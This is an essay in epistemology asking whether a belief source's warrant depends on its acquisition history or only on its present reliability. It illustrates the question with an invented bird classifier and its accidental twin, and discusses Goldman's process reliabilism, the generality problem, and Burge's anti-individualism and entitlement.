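# Does a learned system's reliability depend on how it was acquired or only on its present outputs?

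## Reliability, warrant and three kinds of history

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and of the standards for judging beliefs. Reliabilism, one of its leading theories, ties those standards to truth. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) describes the core idea that whether a belief is justified depends largely on whether it is reliably formed. Beliefs come from many sources, such as eyesight, memory, instruments and computer models that learn from examples, and each source has a past that made it work as it does. Philosophers disagree about whether that past matters. Two sources may give the same answers today although one learned to give them and the other acquired the ability by accident. Some philosophers think the accident makes the answers less worthy of belief. Others think only accuracy counts, and still others think a believer's present experience can justify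 a belief whatever its origin or accuracy.

A computer program names the bird in a photograph. Its makers trained it on forty thousand labelled pictures of robins and wrens at garden feeders, adjusting its internal settings, a long list of numbers, until it made few mistakes. In a thought experiment, an electrical fault scrambles an unused disk in another city, and by coincidence the scrambled bits form a file identical to the trained one. On the same kind of computer, the two files produce identical labels for any given photograph. Nobody trained the second file or copied it from the first, and no picture of a bird influenced it. Such a coincidence will never happen, but the example holds the present workings of the two systems fixed and varies only their past.

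### A measure of reliability

Reliability, as the word is used from here on, is the share of a system's outputs that are correct over a stated range of cases. A distribution, D, specifies the range: the kinds of case that the system meets and how often each kind occurs. Let s(x) be the output of system s on case x, and let c(s(x), x) equal 1 if that output is correct for x and 0 if it is not. Then

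R(s, D) = the probability that s is correct on a case drawn from D = Σ D(x) · c(s(x), x),

where the sum runs over all cases x and D(x) is the probability of drawing x. With many similar cases it is easier to group them, multiply the accuracy within each group by the group's frequency, and add. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the classifier's accuracy within each group is the same in both places.

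| Photograph | Accuracy of the classifier | Frequency at a garden feeder | Frequency in a wood at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, good light | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Wren, good light | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Robin, poor light | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Wren, poor light | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

At the feeder, R is 0.50 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.92. In the wood, it is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.63. The same classifier therefore has two reliabilities, so a claim that it is reliable is incomplete without a specified distribution.

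The trained file s and its accidental twin t give the same answer for every photograph x, so s(x) = t(x). If the same answers count as correct for both, then c(s(x), x) = c(t(x), x). Since the formula has no term for how a file was produced, the two sums match term by term, and R(s, D) = R(t, D) for every D.

That result is easy to overinterpret. It leaves open which D matters, and it concerns only reliability, which may not be all that makes a belief good. It also assumes that there is a shared standard of correctness and that the two functions match on every photograph, which no tester could check one photograph at a time.

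### Warrant and defeat

Warrant is whatever makes a belief good to hold in the way that knowledge requires. A lucky guess can be true without warrant. Most of the literature uses "justification", which suggests reasons the believer could give on demand, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* traces part of the dispute over reliabilism to this suggestion. "Warrant" is more neutral and covers cases with and without such reasons. The warrant at issue here is that of a person who reads "wren" on the screen and believes it, or who looks and sees a wren, so the classifier itself need not have beliefs.

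*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979), which gave reliabilism about justification its best-known form, doesn't set a minimum value for R and says only that perfection is not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places the threshold well above one half. A score of 0.92 would presumably pass, and whether 0.63 would is arguable.

A believer can also lose warrant while the source stays just as reliable, which philosophers call defeat. In Goldman's example, Jones's parents tell him that he had amnesia at seven and later developed false memories of that year. They made this up, and his memories are genuine, but Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents. Goldman judges his beliefs unjustified if he keeps trusting the memories anyway. Defeat can be undone. Beddor describes a museum visitor who sees a red sculpture, and a member of staff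 tells her it is white and lit by red lamps. The curator then explains that the staff member has confused two exhibits, and the visitor regains at least some of the warrant she had lost, although R for her eyesight in that room has stayed the same throughout.

### Where the past could come in

First, history might determine which distribution counts. Reliabilists usually define reliability over some "relevant domain" of situations, and Beddor sets out several ways to choose it. One is to count the situations in which the process can fulfil its function. Larry Wright's widely used account of functions is historical. It says that a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood. The trained classifier has its settings because they sorted birds at feeders, so the feeder column of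 the table counts and the relevant figure is 0.92. Its accidental twin is not there because of anything it does, so on this account it has no function, no normal conditions, and therefore no distribution on which to score it.

Beddor notes a similar problem with the case of Renée, in which a deceiving demon causes all of her perceptual experiences. If she grew up in a world like ours and then moved to the demon's, her eyesight keeps the function it had. If she and all her ancestors lived under the demon, her eyesight never acquired the function of tracking anything, so it has no normal conditions. Some accept this consequence, and others will find it hard to believe. In any case, the past is not the only possible basis for choosing D. Beddor also mentions situations close to the believer's own, and a warden using a camera in a wood at dusk has every reason to care about 0.63, whatever pictures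 the makers used.

The past could also determine what the outputs represent, and therefore which are correct. On causal theories of content, to use Beddor's example, my concept of my neighbour Fred is about Fred and not his identical twin partly because Fred is the one I have dealt with. A label's meaning can depend on history in the same way. The British robin and the American robin are different species with similar red breasts. Suppose a British team and an American team each train a classifier on local pictures and end up with identical files, which label both birds "robin". If each label means what its trainers meant by it, then on a set of photographs that is 80 per cent American robins and 20 per cent British, the American classifier is right 80 per cent of the time and the British one 20 per cent. The files compute the same function but have different values of R, because c differs.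 If the label of a file that nobody trained means nothing, the file's R is undefined rather than low.

With software, whoever reads the label can decide what it means. No outside reader assigns meaning to what a person sees, so it is much harder to explain where the content of perception comes from.

Even if D and the standard of correctness are settled and are the same for two systems, some philosophers would also require a respectable origin for warrant. Beddor retells Keith Lehrer's case of Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly implanted in Truetemp's head an accurate thermometer and a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, has no idea why, and does not check. Lehrer denies that the belief is justified. Jack Lyons attributes the problem to the ability's origin. He holds that a belief not based on inference is justified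 only if it comes from what he calls a primal system, which develops through learning together with innate constraints, and a surgical implant develops through neither. Beddor resists this requirement, because a clairvoyant who gained an accurate faculty in a radioactive accident seems to him no worse off than relatives who evolved theirs. Truetemp is a poor test of whether origin matters, because he also has ordinary evidence that people cannot tell the temperature to half a degree. That defeating evidence alone might explain what is wrong with his belief.

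Finally, history might be only evidence about R. A tester who has seen a few hundred outputs can use information about how the system was trained to judge the rest. This information changes the tester's estimate of R but not R itself, so even someone who thinks that warrant depends on accuracy alone can use it. The accidental twin was never trained, but for anyone who knows that its file is identical to the trained system's, the trained system's training record is good evidence about the twin too.

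### From observed outputs to acquisition history

Suppose the tester runs both files on 200 feeder photographs and each labels 184 (92 per cent) correctly. Those outputs are a small sample of the full input-output function, which covers every photograph anyone could present. A simple lookup table could match the sample by storing the same 200 photographs with the same 200 labels and outputting "wren" for everything else. Its function is quite different from that of the files, and testing it on another 200 photographs would probably show this.

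A far larger list could store the classifier's label for every possible photograph. It would have the same function as the classifier, and so the same R on every D. But it would differ in its operating process, the mechanism that now turns inputs into outputs, because it would look labels up, while the classifier computes them from patterns of light and colour. The accidental twin shares even the classifier's operating process and differs from the trained file only in its acquisition history, which is how it came to have the mechanism.

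People rarely consider the mechanism when they judge whether something is reliable. In an example of Goldman's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots, and he can conclude that her way of shooting is fairly reliable without being able to describe it in detail. That seems right, but the inference depends on an assumption. Goldman observes in the 1979 paper that people mostly take it for granted that the observed frequency of truth would roughly hold in the long run and in realistic situations that never arise. They make no effort to distinguish these frequencies, and he leaves his own theory vague on the same point. The vagueness does little harm while the frequencies agree, but they can differ, as with a feeder camera at dusk.

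### The history of a belief, a capacity and a content

"History" has at least three objects in these debates, and an argument about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

The history of a single belief is how the believer formed and kept it. Frise, in *Justifying Memory*, discusses two cases from Thomas Kelly in which diners work out a 20 per cent tip. One starts from a bill of $15.50, takes a tenth, doubles it and gets $3.10. The other starts from $13.50, makes a substantial mistake and also gets $3.10. Both then forget the bill, and are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. Kelly holds that only the diner who reasoned correctly has justification for the result, and concludes that some historical theory of justification must be true. Frise, who thinks that the past never matters directly, replies that the cases leave out how things seem to the diners.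 If $3.10 simply feels right to each of them, that feeling may justify both equally. The cases are a problem for his view only if neither diner has any such impression.

A capacity also has a history, such as the classifier's training or the evolution and infant development behind human eyesight. Lyons's condition concerns this history. Goldman's 1979 theory does not, although he named it "Historical Reliabilism". It requires that a belief have a history of reliable cognitive operations, but its principles don't address how the believer became able to perform them. Finally, the history of a content consists of the past interactions that made a state or label stand for one thing rather than another, as with Fred and the two robins.

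A single output involves all three kinds of history. When the trained classifier labels a photograph "wren", the history of the output is a fraction of a second of computation, the history of the capacity is the training run, and the history of the content goes back to the people who wrote "wren" under pictures of wrens. The accidental twin matches the classifier only in the computation that produces the output.

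### Present states and present accuracy

Internalists about justification hold that two believers who are alike internally are justified in believing the same things, and externalists deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes two accounts of what is internal. On one, it is the believer's mental life, and on the other, it is whatever the believer can discover by reflection. Feldman and Conee, in *Internalism Defended*, prefer the first account and call it mentalism. In the philosophy of mind, "internal" often means inside the body, so the acidity of a person's blood is internal in that sense, though epistemologists would call it external.

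A present-state view is an internalism confined to the present, on which warrant depends only on the believer's current mental states, whatever their origin or accuracy. It differs from the output-based view, on which warrant depends only on how accurate the outputs now are over some range of cases, though neither gives the past any direct role. Renée and a person with ordinary sight can have identical experiences, so a present-state view gives them equal warrant, while an output-based view that scores each in her own surroundings gives Renée almost none. Truetemp and someone who reads the temperature off a good wall thermometer may be equally accurate. An output-based view must then give them equal warrant, but a present-state view can distinguish them because only the thermometer reader has the visual experience.

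Frise explains the difference by separating time from space. Whether the past matters and whether the world outside the mind matters are separate questions, so a "time-slice externalism" could ignore the past and still count present external conditions. He finds the reliabilist version about as unattractive as a theory can be, because a process's reliability could then change from one moment to the next. This objection is fair against anyone who takes D to be whatever surrounds the believer at the time. If the camera is moved from the feeder to the wood, R drops overnight from 0.92 to 0.63 even though the classifier hasn't changed. An output-based view that holds D fixed avoids these swings, but its defenders must justify their choice of D without appealing to the past.

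A present-state view has difficulty excluding history entirely. If what a mental state represents depends on past interactions with the world, two people could be physically identical now and still differ in their present mental states. History could then affect their warrant indirectly, through what their mental states represent.

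## Process reliabilism and the history of a belief

A belief can seem unjustified even when it cannot be false. In one of Goldman's examples, Humperdink has been learning logic from Elmer Fraud, a teacher he has no reason to trust. Fraud tells him that any statement made up of at least forty alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a statement, whose seventh alternative is "I exist", and believes it because of Fraud's rule, without noticing that this alternative guarantees its truth. Nobody can believe the statement falsely, because anyone who believes it must exist. Humperdink's belief is still unjustified, and Goldman thinks the fault lies in what caused it. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation are bad causes of belief and often lead to error, whereas perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. This contrast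 is the basis of Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the mental processes that cause it.

Beddor connects cause and history directly, since whatever caused a belief is part of its past. But Goldman counts as causes both what first produced a belief and what now sustains it, so a cause can also be present. Humperdink may be relying on Fraud's rule now. The example therefore shows that a belief's basis matters, which someone who ignores the past could accept. Goldman's case that the past matters rests on how he treats reasoning and memory.

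### The clauses of the 1979 theory

A process, for Goldman, is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, where the outputs are beliefs. He includes only events inside the nervous system, with some hesitation, so the ancestry of a visual belief begins at the eye and not at the bird. Some processes, such as seeing, take no beliefs as inputs, and he calls these belief-independent. Reasoning and memory are belief-dependent, because they start from beliefs the person already has. In outline, the theory has three clauses:

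- A belief is justified if it comes directly from a belief-independent process that is reliable.
- A belief is justified if it comes directly from a belief-dependent process that is conditionally reliable, and every belief that went into the process was itself justified.
- No other belief is justified.

Conditional reliability is the share of a process's outputs that are true when its inputs are true. Goldman needs this separate measure because good reasoning from a false premise will often produce a false conclusion, and memory cannot turn a false belief into a true one. Let q be the probability that all the inputs are true, C the conditional reliability of the process, and E the probability of a true output when some input is false. The probability that the output is true is then

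qC + (1 − q)E.

A process that almost always produces true beliefs from true inputs can still produce mostly false beliefs if few of its inputs are true. Process reliabilism requires the inputs to be justified to keep the proportion of true inputs high.

That requirement makes the theory historical. Whether a conclusion is justified depends on whether its premises were, and they may come from earlier reasoning or from memory, which had inputs of their own. The chain ends only at belief-independent processes such as perception. A belief may have several such chains behind it, and Goldman requires that at least one be sound throughout. Even a belief about one's present pain has a history on his account, because he regards introspection as a very quick look back.

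The clauses have a weakness that Goldman admits in a note. Suppose that each of ten steps in a chain of reasoning has a conditional reliability of 0.9, and that a mistake at any step makes the conclusion false. If the mistakes are independent, the chain preserves truth with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Each step satisfies the clauses, so the conclusion counts as justified although it is probably false. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about this problem, and that one could strengthen the principles. The second remark is more useful for a theory of warrant, because under a historical theory we can measure the reliability of the whole chain as well as of each step.

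To deal with Jones, who ignores his parents' story about his amnesia, Goldman adds another condition: a belief is justified only if the believer has no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. Goldman doesn't require Jones to have a belief about the reliability of his own memory, since that would deny justified beliefs to animals and young children. Recalling evidence he already has, and working out what follows from it, counts as an available process, but gathering new evidence generally does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this condition has trouble when one defeater defeats another. Even after the curator has corrected the staff member, the museum visitor could still take the staff member's word and stop believing that the sculpture is red. Read literally, the condition implies that she lacks the justification she has in fact regained.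 The condition concerns what a believer could do with her evidence now, so Goldman's theory is not entirely about the past.

### A chain that starts from a guess

Goldman contrasts his theory with what he calls current time-slice theories, a phrase he borrows from Robert Nozick. These theories make a belief's justification depend entirely on what is true of the believer at the time of the belief. Examples include Descartes' attempt to rest knowledge on present mental states and the coherence theory, on which a belief is justified by how well it fits with everything else the person now believes. Such theories usually assume that a believer can tell whether her belief is justified. Goldman holds instead that people can have justified beliefs without knowing that they are justified.

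He also mentions a variant of his theory, terminal-phase reliabilism, which requires only the last phase of a belief's formation to be reliable. A person who starts with some unjustified beliefs and reasons from them without error has done as well as anyone could expect, given where she started.

Suppose that Ana wants to know how many usable chairs there are in a hall. Without looking, she guesses that there are 12 rows. She knows that each row has 15 chairs and that 20 chairs are broken, so she calculates that 160 are usable. Suppose also that such guesses are right one time in ten, that her arithmetic gives a true result from true inputs 99 per cent of the time, and that false inputs almost never lead to the right total. The probability that her conclusion is true is then about 0.10. If she had instead counted the rows by a method that is right 95 per cent of the time, the probability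 would have been about 0.94 with the same arithmetic.

The implications of a time-slice theory depend on what is in Ana's mind when she reaches her conclusion. The table is based on a version that gives weight to present memory impressions.

| How Ana got "12 rows" | Goldman's historical theory | Terminal-phase reliabilism | Time-slice theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| She counted them | Justified | Justified | Justified |
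| She guessed, and remembers guessing | Unjustified | Justified | Unjustified |
| She guessed, and now seems to remember counting | Unjustified | Justified | Justified |

Suppose there really are 12 rows. Ana's belief that 160 chairs are usable is then true, and her arithmetic is sound, but she still doesn't know it, because she only guessed the number of rows. Goldman therefore accepts terminal-phase soundness as a kind of justification but thinks it is less closely related to knowledge, which requires some entire history of the belief to be sound. So terminal-phase soundness isn't enough for warrant.

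The case in which Ana seems to remember counting is harder, because nothing in her mind now gives her a reason to doubt the number. A time-slice theorist can say that she is justified and that her lack of knowledge has some other explanation, since many philosophers accept that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Goldman would reply that she is blameless but that her belief came from an unreliable process, though she is in no position to discover this. I doubt that Ana's case alone can decide between them, because each side can explain why she seems reasonable and yet seems not to know the number.

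### Forgotten evidence

Goldman's best-known case against time-slice theories involves a believer who has forgotten the good source of her belief. Suppose a woman read in a careful biography that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809. She has since forgotten the book and cannot say why she believes the date. Goldman holds that her belief can still be justified. Her memory takes the earlier belief as input and produces the same belief now. The earlier belief was justified and memory is conditionally reliable, so her present belief is justified under the second clause. On a time-slice theory, the biography cannot justify her belief, because it is no longer part of her evidence.

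The case matters because much of what people know is like this. Few adults, for example, can say where they learned that Paris is in France. Goldman later warned that if no justification carried over from one moment to the next, people would have very few justified beliefs at any time.

One reply is that the woman still has evidence for her belief. The date comes to mind with confidence, and she knows that her memory for such facts is usually right. Together these might justify her belief, regardless of the biography. But suppose her brother got the same date from a leaflet he had every reason to distrust, and has forgotten the leaflet. He is just as confident, and just as entitled to trust his memory in general. If the reply is right, both beliefs are justified, whereas under Goldman's clauses only hers is. Someone who thinks that justification should guide a person using the evidence she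 has now may welcome this result. It is less appealing if justification is supposed to explain why she knows the date and he doesn't.

The reply must also account for beliefs that are not in mind. While the woman is thinking about lunch, she has no impression of Lincoln's date, yet most people would say that she still knows it. A time-slice theorist can point out that she is now disposed to recall the date. But her brother has the same disposition, so this doesn't distinguish them either.

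Another reply restricts time-slice theories to what a person would be justified in believing, whether or not she believes it. Causes may take time to operate, so a belief's actual basis may depend partly on the past even if the person's evidence does not. Goldman draws the same distinction, calling a belief that someone actually holds, and holds well, justified *ex post*, and a proposition that would be suitable for her to believe justified *ex ante*. He defines the second in terms of the first. A proposition is justified for her *ex ante* if some reliable operation on her total cognitive state would lead her almost at once to an *ex post* justified belief in it. That cognitive state must itself have a good ancestry, so *ex ante* justification depends on history too. The restriction gives time-slice theorists a clearer claim to defend, but Goldman can still dispute it.

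Thomas Kelly, who gave the example of two diners reaching the same tip, one by good arithmetic and one by bad, re-examines the dispute in *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology* (2016). He rejects Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's attempt to account for preserved beliefs in terms of the believer's present condition. He also criticizes a principle about memory that Goldman had proposed, and rests his own case against time-slice theories on reasoning that takes time. In the Lincoln case, memory preserves a justification that already existed, whereas in the tip case a diner starts from a justified belief about the bill and becomes justified in a new belief by working through several steps. A time-slice theorist who explains how memory preserves justification therefore still has to explain how reasoning creates it.

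Kelly's example is also a problem for terminal-phase reliabilism. The diner with the $13.50 bill, who also arrives at $3.10, might have miscalculated a tenth of the bill as $1.55 instead of $1.35 and doubled it correctly, or he might have got $1.35 and doubled it wrongly. If the last phase is the doubling, his conclusion is justified in the first version and unjustified in the second. It is hard to believe that his justification depends on which step he got wrong. Goldman's clauses avoid the problem because a bad step anywhere in the chain makes the conclusion unjustified.

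### Basic processes and acquired methods

So far the relevant history has been that of a single belief. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman also examines the abilities that people use to form beliefs. Hatfield explains in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability* that Goldman proposes to evaluate the processes and methods by which people arrive at their beliefs, as well as the beliefs and their relation to the evidence. Basic processes are, roughly, part of a person's native mental equipment. Methods are acquired procedures, such as long division or reading an X-ray.

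The book also recasts justification in terms of rules. As Alston explains in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, a belief is justified if a right system of rules permits it, and the truth ratio of the processes a system permits determines whether it is right. For methods, Goldman also requires that the person acquired the method through a suitable second-order process, meaning one that produces methods rather than beliefs about the world. Learning from a competent teacher is one such process, and so is trying out a procedure and keeping it because it works. This requirement is the most direct statement of the view that a learned ability needs a good learning history.

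Imagine that Mira never learned to calculate square roots by hand. She finds two recipes in a drawer for calculating the square root of a number n. Both start with a rough guess g and repeatedly replace it with a new one. The correct recipe uses the average of g and n/g. The other, through a copying error, uses the average of g and n/(2g). For n = 10 and a first guess of 3, the correct recipe gives 3.1667 and then 3.1623, which is accurate to four decimal places. The faulty one settles near 2.236. Mira tosses a coin, gets the correct recipe, and uses it for twenty years without checking a single answer.

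Her beliefs are justified under the 1979 clauses if following the recipe is the relevant process, because she starts from a justified belief about n and the recipe is conditionally reliable. The 1986 requirement makes them unjustified, because a coin toss is a poor way to acquire a method. On an output-based view, her beliefs have the same status as those of a classmate who learned the same recipe at school, since both get the same answers.

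The case is a poor test if Mira remembers the toss, because she then has a reason to distrust the recipe, and the condition Goldman added for Jones would already count against her beliefs. The acquisition requirement makes a difference of its own only once she has forgotten the toss and assumes, like everyone else, that she learned the recipe at school. She and her classmate then have the same method and the same confidence in it, and differ only in how they acquired it.

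Mira's good luck isn't enough to explain what is wrong. A natural way to score a second-order process is by the share of the methods it delivers that are reliable. Mira's toss scores 0.5. A random draw from a drawer of nine correct recipes and one faulty one would score 0.9, and a random choice between two correct recipes would score 1. On this scoring, chance does no harm when the available methods are good, and a source scores badly when it could easily have supplied a bad one.

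Merely using a recipe without checking it gives it no more support after ten thousand calculations than after one. But if Mira squares 3.1623 she gets about 10.0001, and a few dozen checks of this kind would give her excellent grounds for keeping the recipe. It would be odd to hold the coin toss against her after that. The requirement is more plausible if acquisition includes whatever later keeps a method in use, just as Goldman includes what sustains a belief among its causes. The checks need not be deliberate, since a carpenter who uses the recipe to cut diagonal braces will soon notice if they don't fit.

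In the unchecked case, a defender of the output-based view can say that Mira was careless but her beliefs are still good, because carelessness in choosing the recipe doesn't make any answer less likely to be true. The defender of the requirement needs a reason to count that carelessness against her beliefs. One possible reason comes from comparing her with Humperdink, whose belief could not be false either. If Fraud had happened to teach him a correct rule, most people would still hesitate to say that Humperdink knew the conclusions he drew from it. The comparison has some force, but Humperdink has no reason to trust Fraud and could notice this, whereas Mira no longer has any sign of the toss.

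The requirement also depends on separating native abilities from acquired ones. Alston complains that Goldman says little about how to do this, though inference to the best explanation must count as acquired. Adult eyesight is harder to classify because it depends on both inborn structure and early experience. If it is a basic process, the 1986 requirement doesn't apply to it, but if it is a method, it needs a suitable origin. Some abilities must be exempt, or every way of learning would itself need a good learning history, and so on without end. But because of this exemption, Goldman's requirement cannot show that origins matter for every reliable ability.

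### Which process was it?

Process reliabilists also face the generality problem, which affects all their claims about reliability. Any actual episode of belief formation belongs to many types of process, and these types may differ in reliability. Feldman pressed the problem against reliabilism in 1985, and again with Conee in 1998. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near his house. His process belongs to the types perception, vision, and visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. The reliabilist needs to say which of these types to assess for reliability.

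The bird classifier shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose it correctly labels a wren in poor light at the garden feeder. The feeder figures yield at least four scores for that one output.

| Type of process | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Labelling a photograph from the feeder | 0.92 |
| Labelling a photograph taken there in poor light | 0.60 |
| Labelling a photograph of a wren taken there in poor light | 0.40 |
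| Labelling this particular photograph | 1.00 |

The last row illustrates a danger Goldman saw in 1979. If a type is so narrow that it has only one instance, its reliability is either 1 or 0, and every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process. He thought people ordinarily classify processes broadly, but he could not say exactly how. He suggested that the relevant processes should accept inputs with any content, which would exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts. That process would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible, but Goldman thought it would not justify the resulting beliefs.

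The same manoeuvre can be applied to Mira's case. A reliabilist who dislikes the 1986 requirement could describe her process as following whichever recipe a coin selects, which is right only about half the time. The flaw in how she acquired the recipe would then count as ordinary unreliability, with no need for second-order processes. But this process includes the coin toss of twenty years ago, so its reliability still depends on her history. The 1986 requirement faces the same problem for second-order processes, because Mira's way of acquiring the recipe was at once a coin toss, a choice between two sheets in a drawer, and a case of learning from written instructions.

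Alston would identify a process by the function it carries out, meaning which belief it produces from each input. If that mapping is reliable, the mechanism's internal workings don't matter to justification, though the belief must still have come from a mechanism that carries out the mapping. On this approach, the classifier and the enormous list of stored labels use the same process because they give the same label to every photograph.

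According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jack Lyons makes finer distinctions, identifying a process by its algorithm, the steps by which the mind handles information, and the values of its parameters. Parameters are psychological variables that affect the processing in a lawlike way. Lighting is a parameter because it changes the speed and accuracy of vision, while the colour of Smith's socks is not. The relevant type includes every psychological process that helped cause the belief, with all the parameter values. Smith's process is therefore something like recognising objects from a certain kind of retinal stimulation, in certain lighting, with his attention spread in a certain way.

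For the classifier, this means that the description includes poor light but not the day of the week. The classifier and the stored list now count as different processes because their algorithms differ. It remains unclear how finely to describe the stimulus. A description that fits only one pattern of stimulation would again risk creating types with a single instance, while a loose one might group easy cases with difficult ones. Lyons's answer at least replaces an arbitrary choice with a question that psychologists can investigate.

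An algorithm and its parameters are features of how a mind works when it forms a belief. On this view, two people who use the same algorithm with the same parameters therefore use the same type of process, whether they learned it or acquired it by accident. If acquisition matters to warrant, a separate condition must account for it, such as Lyons's requirement of a primal system.

Other reliabilists reply that their critics face the generality problem too. Juan Comesaña argues that anyone who distinguishes a well-held belief from a lucky one must say what the belief is based on, and that an account of basing will run into much the same difficulty. If he is right, the problem gives time-slice theorists no special advantage, because they also need to distinguish someone who believes because of her evidence from someone who has the same evidence but believes for another reason. Others rely on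 ordinary judgement. Martin Jönsson showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. Participants largely agreed in their choice of verbs, and their estimates of reliability correlated with their judgements about justification. These results support Goldman's claim to have described the ordinary notion of justification, but agreement on a verb such as "saw" doesn't show that a belief formed in bad light should be judged by the reliability of seeing in general.

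The philosopher Tyler Burge dismisses the generality problem. His confidence makes more sense given his wider view that perceptual psychology discovers real kinds of perceptual state and process. Someone who accepts that view has a principled reason to look to perceptual psychology for the relevant types of process, at least for perception. That answer is harder to give for a method like Mira's, which no science of vision describes.

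## Burge on the environment that gives perception its content

A reliabilist who has settled which type of process produced a belief must still say where to measure that process's reliability. A thought experiment called the new evil demon problem shows why this choice matters. Suppose that Renée, whose experiences all come from a deceiving demon, shares your present experiences, memories and habits of reasoning. You both seem to see a bright screen, but there is no screen in front of her. Her eyesight almost always misleads her, while yours is reliable. Yet she seems to have as much warrant as you do for believing there is a screen, since she is no less careful than you and nothing in her experience could alert her to the demon. If her belief has warrant, then warrant does not require reliability in the believer's own surroundings. Many philosophers have further concluded that it does not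 require reliability at all.

Descartes used a demon to ask whether anyone knows anything about the physical world. In the new evil demon problem, the demon's victim lacks knowledge because her beliefs are false, and the question is whether she also lacks warrant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* credits the problem to Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen in 1983, while Burge, in *Entitlement* (2020), traces it to articles that John Pollock and Cohen published separately in 1984.

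### Goldman's two answers

Goldman's first answer, in *Epistemology and Cognition*, was to measure reliability in "normal worlds", meaning possible worlds that fit people's general beliefs about the actual world. Eyesight is mostly accurate in such worlds, so the victim's belief comes from a process that counts as reliable, even though it fails her. But it is hard to say which general beliefs count, and whose. If most of them were false, a process could count as reliable because it works in worlds quite unlike any that a believer has lived in. In *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988), Goldman criticised his own attempts to define normality and gave them up. He now held that the beliefs of a brain in a vat, the modern counterpart of the demon's victim, are not warranted, though the believer may be blameless. Burge thinks this view "has no appeal".

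Goldman later proposed measuring reliability in the actual world, so we judge the eyesight of the demon's imaginary victim by how well eyesight works here. Burge considers this close to right but not specific enough, because the actual world contains many kinds of place. Even without a demon, a person's eyesight can be unreliable if she wanders into a region where illusions are common.

Suppose a shepherd spends ten years in a clear valley, where her beliefs about distant animals are right 95 per cent of the time. She then spends forty years on a coast where mirages are so frequent that she is right only 40 per cent of the time, and she never finds out. If she forms the same number of these beliefs each year, her lifetime accuracy is (10 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.40) / 50 = 0.51. If warrant depended on that average, she would gradually lose it as her years on the coast accumulated. Burge denies that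 people automatically lose warrant by staying longer in unfavourable places than in favourable ones. He therefore needs a reason to measure her reliability only in the valley. He can't get one by appealing to the actual world, because it includes the coast too.

### Shadows and cracks

Burge's reason is based on how perceptual states come to represent anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains anti-individualism as the thesis that the natures of most thoughts and perceptions depend partly on matters beyond the individual who has them. A mental state's nature is whatever it must have to be that state, including what it represents.

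A case adapted from one that Burge published in 1986 shows how this might be true of vision. When Ivo looks at thin shadows on walls, he regularly enters a certain visual state, V, as his ancestors did. One afternoon a hairline crack of the right width and darkness puts him in V, and he mistakenly sees the crack as a shadow. In a second world there are no such shadows, and V has always arisen from cracks, both in Ivo and in his ancestors. His body is the same as in the first world, and the same pattern of light reaches his eyes that afternoon. It would be strange to say that V represents a shadow in this world, since no thin shadow has ever caused it. V represents a crack here, so Ivo sees the crack correctly.

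The example works because people can represent a kind of thing without being able to distinguish it from everything that looks like it. An opponent who replies that V only ever represented a thin dark line, so that Ivo is right in both worlds, would have to explain why V represents a line on the wall rather than a pattern of light on his retina, which is hard to do without mentioning his relations to walls. Burge's later argument, from 2010, does not rely on such examples. He holds that states representing the environment depend partly on causal relations between the environment and individuals, and that this is a necessary truth we can know by reflection.

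The relations can be indirect. They may have occurred during the perceiver's life or during the evolution of her species, and they need not involve every property she can see. A person can perceive a wall as having a shade of blue that nobody has ever come across, provided she or her ancestors have interacted with other colours in the range.

### Warrant without reasons

A two-year-old who sees a red ball and believes that it is red seems to have warrant for her belief, although she could not defend it. She has no concept of reliability and probably none of perception. Burge uses such believers to distinguish two kinds of warrant, justification and entitlement. A justification is a warrant whose force comes at least partly from a reason. A reason here is something with the structure of a proposition that supports the conclusion and is in the believer's mind or easily available to it. A detective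 who believes Smith is guilty because Smith's fingerprints were on the weapon has a justification. An entitlement is a warrant whose force doesn't come from a reason at all. Burge holds that most beliefs formed directly from perception are warranted by entitlement.

Burge does not count the child's experience of the ball as her reason, because perceptions lack the structure of propositions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares what a perception represents to a map rather than a sentence, and a map cannot serve as a premise. Many philosophers use "reason" more broadly, so part of the disagreement is about words. According to the Encyclopedia, Albert Casullo has argued that Burge's entitlement differs only in name from a kind of justification that Alston had already described. But Burge's claim about the child is substantial whatever the warrant is called, since it means that she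 can have warrant without any beliefs about her eyesight. Adults can have both entitlement and justification, as when someone who sees an apple also reasons that things that look like apples usually are apples.

In 2003 Burge defined justification as warrant by a reason that the believer could bring to mind on reflection. He later dropped this condition because he came to think that a mind might contain reasons that never reach consciousness.

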